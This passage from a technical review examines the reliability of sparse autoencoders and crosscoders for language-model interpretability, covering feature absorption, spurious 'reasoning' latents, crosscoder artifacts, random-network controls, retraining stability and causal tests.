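The reference dictionary is itself limited to properties that researchers thought of. In prompts like "Mary and John", the first name is always the one before "and", so the direction for the order of the names would work equally well if GPT-2 were tracking the word "and" instead. Kissane and colleagues later concluded from SAE latents that GPT-2 partly does track "and". A dictionary can therefore match this kind of reference perfectly without anyone learning which of the two properties the model uses.

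Artificial data avoid this ambiguity, because researchers create the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one such test, in which three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. But recovery rates depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 true features, in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept the 20 strongest latents, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. We can't infer the rate for a language model from either test.

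### Why a latent for S misses "short"

Some latents seem to match a known concept but fail to fire on some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied whether SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have latents for the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although a linear probe could still detect the S and the model could still name the letter.

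A second latent, which responds to the word "short", supplied the S information instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's S direction as the main S latent's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main S latent usually is, so it added a similar amount of S to the activation. Removing this latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first took out its S component, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

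The cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

separate latents: 1 × "starts with S" + 1 × "short", total strength 2

absorbing latent: 1.41 × a direction halfway between them, total strength 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with fewer active latents, which is possible because "short" always starts with S. The S latent then has to stay inactive on "short", because otherwise the S would be counted twice. In a toy model with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, its latent absorbed the more general feature, while the two unrelated features were unaffected.

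They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it. The missed cases are also hard to predict. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly would not see the words it misses.

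Despite absorption, someone browsing the dictionary would still learn that the model represents first letters. But someone studying how the model spells "short" might see a latent for that word lead straight to the letter S, and conclude that the model has memorised the word's spelling. Since an attribution graph covers a single prompt, absorption could hide a general mechanism from a researcher who is using the graph to look for it.

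### What newer dictionaries fix

Newer designs have made the clearest progress on absorption. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in December 2024, for substantially reducing both absorption and composition, where one latent merges several concepts. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. A small inner dictionary may have a latent for words starting with S but no room for a "short" latent, so the S latent has to fire on "short" as well.

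Some later designs pursue the same aim by allowing a specific latent to fire only if its more general parent does. *Tree SAE* (2026) introduces another hierarchical design and tests it for absorption, splitting and composition. Dalili and Mahdavi, whose grouped directions also help with curved features, extended the absorption test from first letters to families of related concepts. This is useful because a design that does well on spelling could still fail on meaning.

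Reducing absorption hasn't clearly made latents better at detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka design. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. A better-organised dictionary also doesn't necessarily contain more concepts. For concepts rare in the training text, Lamsiyah and colleagues instead suggest training the SAE on a sample that includes more of them.

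### Do these tests count against discovery?

Peng and colleagues reply that discovery requires only a suggestion that researchers can check, so even a poor detector may be useful.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset with an AUC of only 0.76. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical, which led the researchers to suspect that the dataset was mislabelled. Three language models then re-examined 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote contradicted about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent did considerably better than a probe trained on the faulty labels. But the researchers later found that the disagreements of an ordinary logistic regression would have raised the same suspicion.

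The reply by Peng and colleagues works for wrong hypotheses but not for missing ones. If a latent leads researchers to hypothesize that surprise attracts clicks, they can test that and reject it if it's wrong. But if the dictionary has no latent for surprise, they have nothing to test and don't learn that a hypothesis is missing.

Sam Marks, who led the hidden-goal audit at Anthropic, made a more specific objection in an exchange with Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the 113-task study and the harmful-intent study. Nanda had written that people originally hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break down activations completely. Nanda thought that finding unknown concepts was still promising and that the probing work had tested the other two hopes. Marks disagreed that it had tested them, because even if an SAE divided activations completely into understandable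 latents, a probe on a few of those latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Marks argued that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

This objection holds for sparse probes, but not for the probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the whole reconstruction. Suppose harmful intent depends a little on each of 200 concepts, and a perfect dictionary has a latent for every one. A probe limited to 20 latents has to ignore the other 180, so it can fail even though the dictionary is perfect. But a perfect dictionary would also reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe trained on the whole reconstruction would do as well as a probe trained on the original activations. The drop of 0.048 is therefore a shortcoming of the dictionary.

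Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes succeed and SAEs don't. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse performance, but saw a large gap as suggesting that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Nanda also stressed that the change of priorities came from many results together, and that finding uses for SAEs shouldn't have been so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

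Nanda and Marks disagree less about discovery than about its importance. Nanda thought most of the best applications of SAEs were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses, but wasn't sure this should be the field's main focus. Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and thought more would come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no labelled data can isolate the part that matters.

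Marks did accept one kind of probing test as fair, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, asking a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and dropping those it ranked lowest. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for another, far less than the probes had lost when the texts changed. Removing irrelevant latents couldn't help much when even the relevant one did not activate on French text.

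### What a recovery rate would imply

Suppose a dictionary has latents for a share r of the concepts that researchers know a model represents. If it recovers unknown concepts at the same rate, then

unknown concepts missed = unknown concepts found × (1 − r) / r

If researchers have found 10 unexpected concepts and r is 0.8, they have probably missed two or three. If r is 0.5, they have missed about 10. If r is 0.08, as in the harsher of the artificial tests, they have missed about 115.

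Mechanisms are harder to recover than single concepts because they usually involve several concepts. If a mechanism can be recognised only when the dictionary contains three specific latents, and each has an independent 80% chance of being there, the chance of having all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. With five latents, it is about 33%.

All this assumes that unknown concepts are as easy to recover as known ones, but they could be harder or easier. Researchers tend to know about concepts that are common and easy to describe, and SAE training favors giving latents to common concepts over rare ones. In that case, r would overstate the recovery of unknown concepts. On the other hand, researchers chose concepts such as harmful intent because people care about them, and the model may use different concepts. An SAE could do badly on the researchers' list and still recover most of the concepts the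 model uses.

The benchmarks also don't provide a value for r. The 2.2% from the 113 tasks is the rate at which SAE probes beat other methods, and AxBench includes only concepts that a latent seemed to represent. Research on first letters comes closer to measuring r. Chanin and colleagues found that for each of the 26 letters, one or at most a couple of latents stood out as matching the probe's direction, although how well they tracked the letter varied with the SAE's sparsity. No SAE matched the probe's accuracy, so the dictionaries failed at detecting first letters, but they succeeded almost completely at providing latents that could suggest the concept.

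Those letters are far from a random sample of all concepts, since they are simple, familiar and closely related. Even if they were a random sample, 26 successes out of 26 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%. To estimate r for discovery, researchers could choose varied concepts that probes can detect, making the choice without consulting the dictionary's labels. They could then show the texts that activate the relevant latents to people who don't know the concepts, and count how many concepts those people name.

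## Reported features that failed later tests

Besides missing concepts, dictionaries can lead researchers to report a feature that turns out to mean something else or to be an artifact of the dictionary's training. This risk is greater for unexpected findings because earlier research doesn't independently support them, and because researchers often find them by looking through thousands of latents, some of which may look striking by chance.

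*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with a famous demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

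The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary. Suppose 10 of 16,384 latents track some property, and a test detects all 10 but also passes 1% of the others. About 164 latents then pass by mistake, so only about 6% of those that pass track the property. If someone had picked a single latent before the test and picked wrongly, it would have had a 1% chance of passing.

Later tests don't always refute a finding outright. Tests that failed to find line-break planning in small models did not refute the result from Haiku, and later work on month arithmetic changed the explanation but still included the circle. In the two cases below, later tests overturned the original interpretation of many of the reported features.

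### Latents for reasoning, or for the word "wait"

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Several groups compared how strongly SAE latents activate on this reasoning and on other text, and interpreted the latents that differed most as features of reasoning. Steering with some of them made models reason at greater length. But written reasoning has its own vocabulary, such as "wait", "but" and "let". This comparison would also select a latent that merely detects "wait", and strengthening that latent could change the model's style without affecting how it reasons.

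*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate reasoning features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, it took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, found the words that most activated each latent, and inserted a few of those words into web text. This made 45–90% of the latents significantly more active, depending on the combination.

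That range includes increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. It also counts each latent's strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes it easier to qualify by chance. However, in the three main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect, rising by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted words. For each, they used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what pattern the latent detected, write text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase real reasoning to remove the pattern. All 248 latents failed the test because they activated on the text without reasoning and barely activated on the paraphrased reasoning. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

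The test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. Running it on latents with a well-established meaning, such as Arabic text, would show how often good labels fail.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour such cues. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning contains a "wait" direction with strength 1, and the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 each. Both parts have the same total size, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the directions are perpendicular and the dictionary has a latent for each, the sparsity penalty lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other 100 strengths become zero. The example shows how an SAE could lose the reasoning and keep the cue, but not that this happened in the models they tested.

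The latents still distinguish written reasoning from web text, and some may combine a verbal cue with something deeper. Reasoning could also be spread over many latents. In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened three latents in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but two of the drops are large. The latents can therefore affect the model, though steering them at twice their highest normal activity may simply have disrupted it.

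Even if the original interpretation had held up, it would have been a confirmation, because researchers had used labelled texts to look for reasoning.

### Latents that seemed unique to a chat model

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has a single strength but two directions, one for each model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and found latents whose direction in the base model had almost no length. They suggested that these latents represented concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

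Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training penalty can produce the same pattern. For a latent with strength f, the penalty is proportional to

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with f = 3 and directions of length 1. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for one shared latent and 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6 for two separate latents, one for each model. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can look like one that is new in the chat model. The penalty can also shrink the base direction to zero when the concept is present but weaker in the base model.

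To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent's direction in the chat model and calculated how much of it was needed to fit the activations of each model:

ratio = best multiple for the base model / best multiple for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The researchers also trained a second kind of crosscoder, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. This limit favours a shared latent over two separate ones because the shared latent takes up only one place.

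| Fine-tuned model | Original method: apparently new latents | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | Of these, ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Earlier research had mostly suggested that fine-tuning adjusts what a model already has, so thousands of new concepts would have been a surprise. The correction removed a large share of them.

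The surviving latents help explain the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 of the BatchTopK latents by how specific they seemed to the chat model. They then added each half of the ranking to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few words of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the bottom half closed 6%. Individual latents responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. These details are useful but not very surprising, because developers train chat models to handle such prompts. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a surviving latent is a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

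### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

One control that applies to any dictionary finding is to train a dictionary on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe a sample of latents from each dictionary, then scored how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated the latents.

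In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest model, random networks scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

A random network can produce readable latents because it still receives meaningful text. Each token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so a dictionary can learn to recognise it. When Heap and colleagues replaced this list in the trained network with fresh noise each time a token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

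In random networks, however, latents in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens, while the later layers of trained networks had latents that responded to a wider range. Simon and Zou found a similar contrast in their protein dictionaries.

This control therefore shows that being able to name a latent does not prove that it reflects something learned. It casts less doubt on findings like the "rabbit" features, which were active at a line break before the word had appeared. Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". Simpler methods need the test too, since the same researchers found that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance in a language model with random weights.

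### Dictionaries with random directions

The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with each latent's direction fixed at random, so training could determine only when and how strongly each latent activated. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

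The milder version did about as well as a normal SAE on descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. With fully fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Even then, the best single latent for a known concept, such as a topic or a language, could match a normal SAE's accuracy of 0.70, because some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance.

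The milder version is less random than it sounds because it leaves plenty of room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept. If the direction can move until its similarity to its starting point falls to 0.8, it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept.

Given these results, good average scores don't prove that a dictionary has found the network's own units. The results don't show that every latent is arbitrary, and the researchers present them as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. The researchers did not test transcoders, so the numbers may not apply to attribution graphs. The most useful version of this control for a particular finding is to repeat the experiment with random latents, as Vetter and colleagues did for personas.

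### Training the same dictionary again

Researchers can also check whether a latent reappears when they retrain the dictionary from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single latent in the other dictionary. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of their latents for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

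More training data makes separate runs more likely to find the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. The dictionaries trained on less data often reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another run would find the same latents.

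A latent may still be genuine if it appears in one dictionary but not another. Paulo and Belrose found such a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had no close match.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. Together, though, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so each run seems to divide that part differently.

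Retraining tests whether a finding depends on one lucky run, but not what a latent means. A latent for "wait" could reappear every time and still not represent reasoning. Errors caused by the training method also tend to recur. Minder and colleagues found the same problems in a crosscoder that another group had trained independently. A better check is a different kind of method, such as the written descriptions of activations that also pointed to "rabbit" before Claude Opus 4.6 began its second line.

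### What a causal test adds

None of these controls shows that the network uses a feature. To show that, researchers have to change the feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate such a result as moderate evidence for a mechanism, stronger than finding that certain features are active together. Stronger evidence also requires tests of other possible routes and, if the edit uses a dictionary, a way to keep the dictionary's errors out of the result. Comparing the edit with others of the same size also helps, as does using values that occur naturally in the model.

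Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can create a path that the model doesn't normally use, which is why checking other routes matters. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in one prompt and −1 in another, depending on the concept, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second controls the answer but is 0 in both prompts. If researchers copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the first prompt's activation, (1, 0), into the second's, (−1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the answer changes, although the model never used this route to process the concept.

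Kissane and colleagues' test of the word "and" avoids some of these problems because they copied real activations between runs without using the SAE. The result would hold even if the SAE were badly flawed.

### When false leads are acceptable

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of these corrections. Peng and colleagues reply that a dictionary only has to suggest ideas. If so, it can be useful even when some of its suggestions are wrong or its features are poor detectors. This argument works well for the study of headlines, where the researchers could test each idea on new texts without the dictionary.

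The reply is weaker when the only evidence comes from the dictionary itself. Researchers judged whether a concept was new to a chat model by the length of a direction in the crosscoder, and they had no independent check until Minder and colleagues developed one. A causal test can provide independent evidence, but only if researchers run it on the original model with examples they didn't use to find the feature.

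False leads also take time to check. If a fraction h of leads pass, researchers need an average of 1/h checks to find one that does. In Gemma's original crosscoder, a third of the apparently new latents passed, so finding one took about three checks. In the reasoning model, only one of 59 passed. A rate that low is acceptable if a computer can check every latent in minutes, but not if each check takes a researcher a week.
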